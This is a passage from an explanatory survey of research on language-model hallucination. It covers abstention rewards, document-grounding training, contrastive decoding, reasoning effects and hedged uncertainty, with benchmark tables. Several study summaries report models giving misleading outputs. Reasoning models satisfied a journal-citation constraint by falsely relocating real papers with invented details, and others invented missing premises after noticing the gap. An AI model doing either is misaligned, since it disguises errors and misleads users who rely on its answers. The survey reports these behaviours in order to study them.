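| Right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL clearly beats R-tuning, with 17.9 points more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. Whether it also beats the three-valued reward depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If that penalty equals the credit for a right answer, KARL scores 26.0 and the three-valued reward 23.4. If the penalty is three times the credit, KARL scores −7.4 and the three-valued reward 0.4. For Qwen2.5-7B, the three-valued reward scores higher even when the penalty equals the credit, 6.8 to 2.1.

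KARL's best result is on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that it didn't train on. Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, while right answers rose from 55.8% to 57.7%. But the model trained only for right answers got 66.0% right and 34.0% wrong, so KARL still withheld some right answers that this training could have elicited. If we assume KARL would give that model's answers when forced to respond, its choices of when to answer have an AUROC of about 0.80, so the discrimination gap remains.

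Training on trivia also affected reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the three-valued reward raised Llama's abstentions from 2.1% to 28.1% and cut its right answers from 64.3% to 53.4%, a relative drop of 17%. With KARL, Llama still answered 62.5% correctly, though with more errors. Neither method caused harm on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues likewise found a small gain there, from 83.0% to 84.6%. Testing on a single maths benchmark can therefore miss the damage.

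### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Rewards for factual answers don't measure whether an answer came from the supplied document. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German company Aleph Alpha trains models to base their answers on the document, using a game adapted from the theory of interactive proofs. The language model in training is called Arthur. Two procedures, Merlin and Morgana, hide parts of the document. Merlin leaves the evidence for the right answer visible, while Morgana hides it.

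*Bounding Hallucinations*, a plain-language account by preprint co-author Parcalabescu, gives the example of a buyer who found a defect 15 working days ago and has now notified the supplier by signed letter. The contract requires notice to be in writing and given within ten working days. If Merlin leaves the deadline in place, Arthur should answer that the notice is late. If Morgana hides the deadline, only the writing requirement remains. The letter meets that requirement, so an untrained model may answer that the notice is in time. Arthur should instead answer that the document doesn't settle the question.

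To find the decisive sentence, a program hides each sentence in turn and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. Merlin then hides the sentences that matter least and Morgana those that matter most. The program repeats this as the model learns, so the gaps keep matching what the model currently relies on. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

loss = 0.25 × loss(original) + 0.5 × loss(Merlin) + 0.25 × loss(Morgana)

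Each loss is low when Arthur gives a high probability to an acceptable response. A developer can raise Morgana's weight to make the model more cautious, at the risk of losing answers that the evidence supports.

On Morgana's documents, the preprint accepts either a refusal or the right answer, but Parcalabescu's account accepts only a refusal. Suppose Morgana hides Ali's train journey and leaves "Ali lives in Paris". The preprint's rule allows the answer "France", while the stricter rule penalises it, even though it is about 99% likely to be right. The stricter rule stops a model from presenting memorised answers as if they came from the document, but it also teaches the model not to combine weak evidence with background knowledge.

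Deiseroth and colleagues compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning. The table below gives the results for Llama 3.2 1B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The last two rows cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given the full documents.

| | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Merlin-Arthur training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, full documents | 51% | 80% | 83% |
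| Right answers, Merlin's documents | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| No wrong answer, Morgana's documents | 35% | 26% | 90% |

The method greatly reduced wrong answers when evidence was missing and kept accuracy on full documents, but accuracy fell eight points on Merlin's documents, where the evidence was supposed to be sufficient. The gain also depended on the questions. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 1B avoided wrong answers on 91% of Morgana's documents after either kind of training, while Qwen3 4B's rate fell from 92% to 85%.

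The two error rates also put a minimum on how much an answer depends on the document. If *c* is the error rate on Merlin's documents and *s* the rate of wrong answers on Morgana's, the combined error is approximately

*e* = *c* + *s*/(1 − *c* + *s*)

The guaranteed information is 1 − *H*(*e*) bits, where *H* is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *e*. When both error rates are 10%, *e* is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. The guarantee covers only dependence on the document, so a model that faithfully repeats a false document can score well.

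Parcalabescu also reports a small test from August 2026 on German environmental law. A model had to decide whether a pipeline's case file met each of 100 legal conditions, and on 22 of them the file didn't settle the matter. Aleph Alpha's 30-billion-parameter model recognised 20 of those 22 after Merlin-Arthur training and 11 without it. The trained model gave five wrong verdicts across all 100 conditions, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.8.

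Opus 4.8 was nevertheless the most accurate system overall. It gave 15 wrong verdicts, so it got at most 85 items right, and Aleph Alpha's model can't have got more than that. Since Aleph Alpha's model gave only five wrong verdicts, it must have declined at least ten questions that the file answered. Whether having fewer wrong verdicts justifies those missed answers depends on how much harm a wrong legal verdict does.

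### Asking for the missing premise

A model can also ask the user for missing information. *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models given incomplete maths problems often wrote that they needed more information, then wrote something like "let us assume" and invented it. The paper's training method, GRIL, rewards a model for stopping instead of inventing the missing information.

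Qiu and colleagues removed one sentence containing a number from each of many maths problems and checked that the problem had become unsolvable. They mixed these with an equal number of complete problems. On an incomplete problem, the model gets a reward for asking for the missing information, and this reward halves with every turn it delays. It then receives the missing sentence and gets a larger reward for solving the problem. On a complete problem, it gets a reward for the right answer and a penalty for asking for information it already has.

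The share of incomplete problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B recognised rose from 4.6% to 90.8%, and the share it eventually solved rose from 1.8% to 61.6%. Telling the model that problems might lack information raised the solved share only to 21.0%, and fine-tuning on examples raised it to 31.6%.

The penalty for needless questions kept false alarms low. In a separate test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems, 96.1% of the problems the trained model flagged were incomplete. Together with its detection rate, this implies that it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the complete problems, compared with about 2.2% before training. Its accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems still rose from 52.0% to 69.7%. Some of that gain may come from practice on maths, but GRIL lowered the fabrication rate without reducing accuracy on these problems.

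These problems have a sharp boundary between enough information and too little, and the program always supplied the missing sentence correctly. Everyday evidence rarely meets either condition. For example, a question about how many wheels five cars have doesn't state that a car has four, but a sensible reader fills the gap without asking. GRIL's gains carried over to commonsense questions with a premise removed. This shows that the model detects removed premises in other kinds of questions, but not that it still fills harmless gaps.

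### Changing the choice of words

Contrastive decoding leaves the model's weights alone and changes how it selects each token. The system computes two sets of probabilities and favours tokens that do better in one than in the other. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives a general formula for the score of a candidate *w*:

*s*(*w*) = *a* log *p*₊(*w*) − *b* log *p*₋(*w*)

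Here *p*₊ is the preferred prediction, *p*₋ is the reference, and *a* and *b* set their weights. In context-aware decoding, *p*₊ is the prediction with the document and *p*₋ the prediction without it. Suppose a document wrongly places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town, and a user asks where they took place. With *a* and *b* both 1, invented probabilities give these scores:

| Candidate | With the document | Without it | Score |
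|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.47 |
| Cape Town | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.69 |
| Durban | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 4.61 |

Durban has the highest score because the document raised its probability a hundredfold, even though that probability is still very low. A plausibility rule prevents this by scoring only candidates whose *p*₊ is high enough, for instance at least a tenth of the highest. Cape Town then has the highest score. This answer is faithful to the document but false, and without the contrast Paris would have ranked first. Huang points out that the method can increase faithfulness and factual error at the same time.

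The formula also works against conclusions that were already likely before the model read the source. Suppose reading Greg and Betsy's conversation raises the probability of "son" from 0.50 to 0.80 and that of "nephew" from 0.02 to 0.10. "Son" is now eight times as likely as "nephew", but with equal weights the decoder picks "nephew", because its probability rose by a factor of 5 and that of "son" by a factor of only 1.6. Cao and colleagues compared the same two probabilities to judge whether an item was right, which is safer than rewarding the increase alone.

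DoLa contrasts the predictions of the network's final layer with those of an earlier one, on the idea that facts emerge in later layers. Huang notes that a token's probability can also grow across layers because the model is becoming more confident in a mistake. Contrastive decoding with abstention combines predictions from the model's memory, the document and a prompt to abstain, weighting each by confidence. The model can then decline to answer when neither memory nor the document is useful.

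Activation steering acts earlier, on the numbers that pass between the network's layers (its activations). A developer might average the activations separately over truthful and untruthful answers, subtract the untruthful average from the truthful one, and add the difference to the model's activations as it writes. This relies on the difference representing truthfulness. If the truthful examples are also shorter or more guarded, steering can make the model terse or guarded instead. Strengthening a pattern that predicts truth also may not make the model's statements truer.

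### Fewer errors or less description

In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) examined whether such methods improve models or only make them cautious. They applied six methods to three seven-billion-parameter vision-language models, which describe images and answer questions about them. Two methods use contrastive decoding, two adjust the model's attention, and two modify its internal states.

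A captioning model can invent fewer objects simply by mentioning fewer objects, so Fazli and colleagues measured both invented objects and real ones. On CHAIR, a test of photo captions, the hallucination rate correlated with recall, the share of real objects that the captions mentioned (0.73). On AMBER, a similar test, it correlated with coverage of the image (0.70). Methods with fewer hallucinations thus tended to describe less. AFTER, which modifies internal states, had the lowest hallucination rate on AMBER but also covered less of the image. The two contrastive methods added both real and invented objects.

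Only CAAC, which adjusts attention, and CEI, which modifies internal states, reduced hallucination on CHAIR without losing recall. No method both raised recall and lowered hallucination. Fazli and Ziwei Zhu, who co-wrote the study, also helped develop CAAC and CEI, so an independent replication would be useful.

The study is also limited because it tested small, old models and used each method's default settings without tuning them for each model. A correlation across methods doesn't show why any one of them reduced hallucination. The results don't cover methods that retrain a model, such as KARL or GRIL.

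Scoring captions by the objects they name also reveals little about inference. A caption that says people are waiting for a bus goes beyond the visible objects, and neither CHAIR's nor AMBER's main measures credit this inference. MMSTAR, which asks questions that require looking at an image, is a better test of inference. No method improved the average MMSTAR score on more than one of the three models, and most made logical reasoning worse on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. Effects on individual subjects were large but inconsistent. AGLA, the other attention method, raised LLaVA-1.5's maths score by 6.4 points but lowered its science and technology score by 10.4.

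## Whether longer reasoning improves inference or adds fabrication

A developer can also let a model write more before it answers. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps, and the final answer depends on them. Developers typically train these models with reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

Reasoning steps can connect facts into a sound conclusion. Asked which country Ali lives in, a model might write that no train runs from Texas to Marseille, so Ali's Paris must be the French one. But any step can also add an unsupported premise. If the model writes that Ali works for a firm in Lyon, which neither document mentions, any conclusion it draws from that job is also unsupported.

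Suppose a conclusion needs five steps, and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Checking each step can raise this probability if it catches errors before the model builds on them. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model redoes each rejected step once with the same 95% reliability. Each step is then right 98.8% of the time, and the whole chain about 94% of the time. This only helps if the check can detect the error. A calculator can catch an arithmetic mistake, but a model that has learned a falsehood will probably approve it on a second reading.

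### Steps that help a model remember

Reasoning helps even when there is little to infer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models, so the stored knowledge stayed the same. On SimpleQA Verified, where most questions ask for a single fact, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 20.6% right without reasoning and 27.9% with it. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, it got 26.2% right, so much of the gain doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning.

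The content of the reasoning also matters. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but found the right name after listing the kings in order. Because recalled facts can be false, Gekhman and colleagues checked them using a model with web search. Attempts that contained only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for attempts with at least one false fact. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts with correct facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. Checking steps can therefore improve accuracy, although a system with web search could have looked up the answer directly.

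In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when shown the text leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they seemed not to have stored. A model that declines to answer before reasoning may therefore withhold an answer it could have found.

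Reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) observed in Qwen3 models on trivia questions.

### Known facts and wrong conclusions

A model can have every fact it needs and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called TrapQA to detect such cases. Its first part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. In a simplified example, a physicist made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model that follows the familiar link between relativity and Einstein wrongly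 chooses Einstein.

Two separate questions, called probes, test whether the model knows the decisive fact about each scientist. Another version of the test includes both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong, names only | Wrong, names only, when both probes were right | Wrong, profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
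| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0% |

Depending on the model and setting, 36–80% of the errors occurred on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly. Some of those probe answers may have been guesses, but the errors nearly disappeared once the profiles were in the prompt.

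More reasoning removed most of the errors for Claude and DeepSeek, including errors on facts they knew. This would be expected if the reasoning steps combine separate facts. GPT-5.2 improved little, and Gemini made 19 more errors. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates may be misleadingly low.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are common in the training data. The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence that the errors occur. If a bias toward famous names caused them, models would err more often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, but every model erred less often in those cases. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and an award. They couldn't test this because the companies that make the models don't publish their training data.

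TrapQA's second part has 500 everyday choices, modelled on the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there to be washed, but models often recommend walking because the distance is short. Claude chose wrongly in 16.2% of cases, GPT in 8.8%, Gemini in 3.6% and DeepSeek without reasoning in 36.4%.

Stricter grounding would not fix these errors, because the prompt already contains the relevant facts and the right answer depends on an inference it doesn't state. For the scientist questions, fetching the profiles would help, but without them, an instruction to use only the supplied text would just make a model abstain. A confidence threshold would not help much either. Detectors that rely on uncertainty had an AUROC of only 0.53–0.58 on these questions with Llama 3.1 8B, because the model was often confident in its errors.

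Longer reasoning doesn't improve every kind of inference. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models in small simulated worlds where a program tracks what is true. In a grid of rooms and objects, reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.6's errors about the visible scene from 3.7% to 1.7%. But its errors about causes and effects, such as how a fire would spread, rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. GPT-5.5 made the fewest errors overall but still got 25.3% of the cause-and-effect questions wrong. One possible cause is that errors accumulate over many steps. Another is that some of these levels contain notice-boards with false information, which models tended to rely on over their own observations.

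### Meeting a constraint from memory

Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to name ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. This was hard because the best-known work on these topics mostly appeared at conferences. The models had no search tool, had to fill in every field and could not decline. Students then looked up the 250 references from each setting.

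| Reference | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, falsely placed in a journal | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Remainder: real journal articles, some with wrong details | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

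Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored the restriction and gave real conference papers. With reasoning, they followed it more often, but sometimes by changing the facts. One reference listed a well-known NeurIPS paper on forecasting as an IEEE journal article, with made-up issue and page numbers. Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest violations with errors that are harder to detect, since the title and authors are real.

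The last row shows a larger change than the rise in errors. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's share of openly unsuitable references fell by 61.6 percentage points. Its share of real journal articles rose by 52.8 points, and its combined share of distorted and invented references rose by 8.8. For Gemini, the corresponding changes were a fall of 40 points and rises of 28 and 12. GPT-5.2's small rise in invented papers could be due to chance.

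If we ignore the restriction, the share of GPT-5.2's references that were real and accurate rose from 56% to 66% with reasoning, while Gemini's fell from 63% to 49%.

For many topics, the best reply would have been a shorter list of journal articles, with conference papers listed separately. The required format ruled out such replies, which Niimi recommends allowing. The experiment therefore can't show whether reasoning would have led the models to give a shorter list when they ran out of journal articles.

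### Questions with a missing premise

Other experiments let the model decline to answer. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer as posed. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and some gave a firm answer even though their written reasoning included doubts.

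"Abstention" here includes any reply that expresses uncertainty, even one that gives a partial answer, so the 24% covers lost hedges as well as lost refusals.

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 school maths problems. In one, James runs three sprints three times a week, and the solver must find his total distance without being given the length of a sprint. Qwen2.5-32B pointed out the missing number in 44.0% of cases, compared with 16.0% for s1.1, a reasoning model built on it. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 16.5%, and its responses averaged 3,246 tokens on the incomplete problems and 1,226 on the complete ones. But OpenAI's o1 pointed out the missing number in 55.7% of cases, more often than the non-reasoning model GPT-4o (46.9%), so reasoning models aren't necessarily worse at this.

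The same pattern appears in newer open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. Even with this warning, reasoning training made models worse at abstaining relative to answering. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but then kept writing. In a small experiment, people recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than the reasoning models did and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones.

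Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often a model abstains when its reasoning identifies missing information. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking identified the missing information in 52.9% of incomplete questions but abstained in only 21.1%. It therefore answered most of the questions in which it had correctly identified what was missing.

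### Effects of reasoning and effects of rewards

Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in how much they write and how developers trained them. We can separate the effects of these two differences by first keeping a model's training fixed and varying only how much it reasons.

Kirichenko and colleagues did this with s1.1. As its limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy improved, while abstention failed to improve on one set of maths problems and fell on another. Results for o1 were mixed. Several 2026 experiments found little or no harm from extra reasoning:

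- *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that did not exist. It correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect.
- *PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary ones where they lacked knowledge, but GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low.
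- In the grid world of Liu and colleagues, reasoning made no difference to either Claude model's error rate on questions that tested whether it recognised the limits of its evidence.
- *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks questions about videos, found that reasoning raised correct abstention by 4–13 percentage points in one pair of models and lowered it in a Qwen pair. It concludes that the effect depends on how developers trained the reasoning.

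In the second comparison, the models still reason but the reward changes. The usual reward for maths gives no credit for "I don't know". Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models with this reward. Afterwards, none abstained on more than 8% of unanswerable maths problems. They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" was rewarded. Three models then abstained on 79–85% of the unanswerable test problems. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, abstained on only 4%.

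All these models still reasoned before answering, so the missing credit for abstention explains most of the collapse in the three larger ones. GRIL's reward for requesting a missing fact had a similar effect. The evidence from frontier models is less direct, because their developers don't publish the rewards.

The new reward lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 90% to 88% on GSM8K and from 55% to 47% on a set of 40 competition problems. The model also learned to abstain on 94% of unanswerable factual questions. But all the answerable test questions were about maths, so the results don't show how many answerable factual questions it would now decline.

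Gu and colleagues compared three remedies: a prompt to check for missing information, a reward that credits abstention, and Judge-Then-Solve, which trains the model to decide first whether a question is answerable and to stop at once if it isn't. The table shows the trade-off in their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

| Remedy | Abstains when a premise is missing | Right answers to complete questions | Utility cost |
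|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Prompt | 65.8% | 94.0% | 3.6% |
| Reward for abstaining | 63.6% | 96.1% | 1.4% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 93.4% | 4.2% |

The reward alone produced most of the improvement and lost the fewest right answers. Judge-Then-Solve correctly abstained on a further 8.8% of the incomplete questions, but its accuracy on the complete ones fell by another 2.7 percentage points. It therefore suits settings where a wrong answer is especially harmful.

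Its definition of an answerable question is also strict, requiring the information supplied to determine a single valid answer. That works for James's sprints, because nothing in the problem makes one length more likely than another. But the definition also makes the question of whose son Johnny is unanswerable, and a model that stopped there would never reach "probably Greg and Betsy's". In such cases the model should keep reasoning after it finds the gap and still express the doubt in its final answer.

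## Stating an inference and marking its uncertainty

A model that can't be certain whose child Johnny is can still reply that he is probably Greg and Betsy's son. The reader then gets the inference and can see that it may be wrong. Yona and colleagues see such hedged answers as a way to avoid the trade-off between errors and lost answers, if the wording matches the model's confidence in each answer.

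### One hundred answers at 60% confidence

In the main example, a model gives 100 answers, each with 60% confidence. If the confidence is calibrated, 60 are right, but the model can't distinguish them from the other 40, so one policy has to cover the whole set.

| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flatly | 60 | 40 | 40 |
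| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error, much as Kim and colleagues do. By that definition, hedging removes all 40 hallucinations without losing any correct answers.

"X is probably true" can be a sound claim even if X turns out to be false, just as a dry day doesn't refute a 60% forecast of rain. But the same 40 wrong answers still reach the reader, and under this definition a developer could cut a reported hallucination rate to zero by adding "possibly" to every sentence. A hedge's value depends on what the reader can do with it.

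As before, a right answer adds 1 to the total value and acting on a wrong one subtracts *L*. Suppose that checking an answer subtracts 0.2 and always shows whether it is right. The table gives the total value of the 100 answers.

| Cost of an error (*L*) | Flat answers, which the reader trusts | Abstention | Hedged answers, which the reader checks if it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
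| 1 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | −60 | 0 | 40 |

A reader could check flat answers too, but would have to check all of them, because the doubtful ones look the same as the reliable ones. If checking is impossible, a reader for whom *L* is 3 can ignore the hedged answers and be no worse off than if the model had abstained. Hedging thus lets readers apply their own thresholds, which matters because a model rarely has information about the stakes. But a reader who overlooks the hedges gets the same results as from flat answers.

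### Comparing the wording with the model's confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure whether hedges match confidence. They compare two quantities for each assertion *A* in a response:

- conf(*A*), the model's intrinsic confidence, is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict *A*.
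- dec(*A*), the decisiveness of the wording, is the probability that a reader would give *A* from the wording alone. A second language model estimates it.

The faithfulness of the response is then

1 − average of |dec(*A*) − conf(*A*)|

Suppose a model gives 1961 as Barack Obama's birth year, and 12 of 20 further answers agree, so its confidence is 0.6. If it states the year flatly, the decisiveness is 1 and the faithfulness is 0.6. If it writes "probably 1961" and readers take that to mean a 70% chance, the decisiveness is 0.7 and the faithfulness is 0.9. Unnecessary hedges lower faithfulness in the same way as missing ones.

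The comparison averages faithfulness evenly over all confidence levels from 0 to 1, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Without instructions to hedge, the GPT and Gemini models tested never did, and they scored 0.52–0.57. Asking them to hedge helped a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but the same instruction got that model only to 0.59 on Natural Questions. Models often hedged answers they would have repeated if asked again, and failed to hedge answers they would have changed.

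Yona and colleagues accept that a model which hedges everything equally gives the reader no information, but the score penalises this only lightly. If a model attached "possibly" to every answer and readers took it to mean 50%, the gap between wording and confidence would average 0.25, for a score of 0.75, which is higher than any score in the 2024 experiments. The right baseline for a model that always sounds certain is 0.5. However, a method's score shows that its hedges are informative only if it exceeds 0.75 or there is other evidence that the hedges vary with confidence.

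A larger problem for inference is that agreement among a model's answers doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. Suppose a model reads Greg and Betsy's conversation 20 times and concludes every time that Johnny is probably their son. A hedged answer counts as agreeing with an unhedged one, so the model's confidence is 1.0. "Johnny is their son" then scores 1, while "Johnny is probably their son" scores about 0.7, even though the conversation leaves real doubt and the hedge is correct.

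Yona and colleagues limit their proposal to factual questions with clear answers that a model recalls, where varying answers are a reasonable sign of a gap in its knowledge. When a model draws a conclusion from incomplete evidence, its hedge should match the probability that the evidence supports. Developers could estimate that probability from frequencies where they exist, as for the Flemish students, or from people's judgements, as in the slider experiments by Chen and colleagues.

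### Teaching models to hedge

Models can learn to hedge their answers according to how consistently they give them. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, built training examples from a model's own answers, so they didn't need to know which answers were right. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how often each answer agreed with the others. They picked a hedge to match from a list based on research into how people understand such words, in which "possible" stands for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% and "very likely" for 80–90%. They used another model to work the hedge into the answer, then trained the original model on the results.

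The table shows OLMo2 13B, an open model.

| Questions | Faithfulness, untrained | Asked to hedge | Trained | Accuracy, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 23.6% → 21.9% |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 44.7% → 41.4% |
| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 66.1% → 65.7% |

The trained model's hedges carried information about its confidence, even though its scores are only just above the 0.75 that uniform hedging would get. On PopQA it used the whole range of phrases, and a model that used the same mix of phrases at random would score only about 0.63.

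They were not always useful, though. In 54% of its PopQA answers, the model described its own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A user who asked who directed the film learns very little from this, and "I don't know" would be clearer. The accuracy figures are also generous, because any answer containing the right name counted as correct, even if it said that person was impossible as the director.

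*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompts alone could make a model's wording match its confidence. Across 16 models and ten sets of questions, ordinary requests for uncertainty helped only slightly, and methods that calibrate confidence against accuracy could make the match worse. Prompts that told a model to reflect on its own confidence did better, improving the match by up to 61%.

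*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines both aims. It trains small models to write a confidence number after each sentence. The reward depends mainly on how closely the number matches the agreement among sampled answers, and partly on accuracy and on calibration against the facts. The model also predicts how well its numbers match this agreement, and training reinforces better-than-average attempts more strongly when that prediction is accurate. A second model then turns the numbers into words, so a developer can change the wording for a new audience without retraining the first model.

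The table gives averages over ten sets of questions. GPT-5 and the Gemini models received the *MetaFaith* prompt.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, method of Eikema and colleagues | 0.66 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new method | 0.82 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B, method of Eikema and colleagues | 0.67 | 38% |
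| Qwen3 8B, new method | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% |

With the new method, both small models score above 0.75, and neither lost accuracy. The earlier method lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 17 percentage points, or 31% of its right answers, so the small losses on OLMo2 don't carry over to every model. The three commercial models would have scored higher if they had used "possibly" every time, because their wording was still often too confident. All three are now some way behind the best models.

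Yona and colleagues warn that training labels can become outdated. If a data set contains "I'm not sure" for a fact that the model has since learned, training on it would teach the model to express doubt it doesn't have. Eikema and colleagues reduce this risk by taking the labels from the model itself and changing its answers as little as possible, but later training could still make the hedges inaccurate. Reinforcement learning handles the problem better because it measures agreement again on the answers the model gives during training.

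A model may also learn only the style of hedging, for example by expressing doubt whenever a question contains a rare name. This rule would score fairly well because models are less consistent about rare names, but it would fail on a rare name that the model knows well.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add hedges afterwards, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does. It treats the confidence a phrase conveys as a distribution rather than a single number. The hedges can be no better than the confidence estimates they are based on, and the most robust estimates it tested require generating several answers to every question, which takes a lot of compute.

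### Confident mistakes

Faithful hedging, like the two-answer check described earlier, can't flag an error that a model makes every time. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and expect that only further learning will remove them. Giving the model a document that contains the right answer would also help.

The size of this problem depends on how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied three measures of confidence to the same written reasoning. They are based on the network's internal states, token probabilities, and how often the model repeats a step when it has to continue from the same point. On HLE, a set of very hard expert questions, the open model QwQ-32B had average confidence scores of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 on these measures, respectively. The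 average decisiveness of its wording was 0.55, which was much too cautious by the first measure but nearly faithful to the model's confidence by the second.

It answered only 11% of these questions correctly. The measures apply to reasoning steps, not final answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, wording that matched any of the three would make a reader trust the reasoning far too much. Gani and colleagues also found that reasoning training alone didn't make wording more faithful, and that prompts that helped ordinary models mostly failed on reasoning models. Yona and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better, so the effect of reasoning is unsettled.

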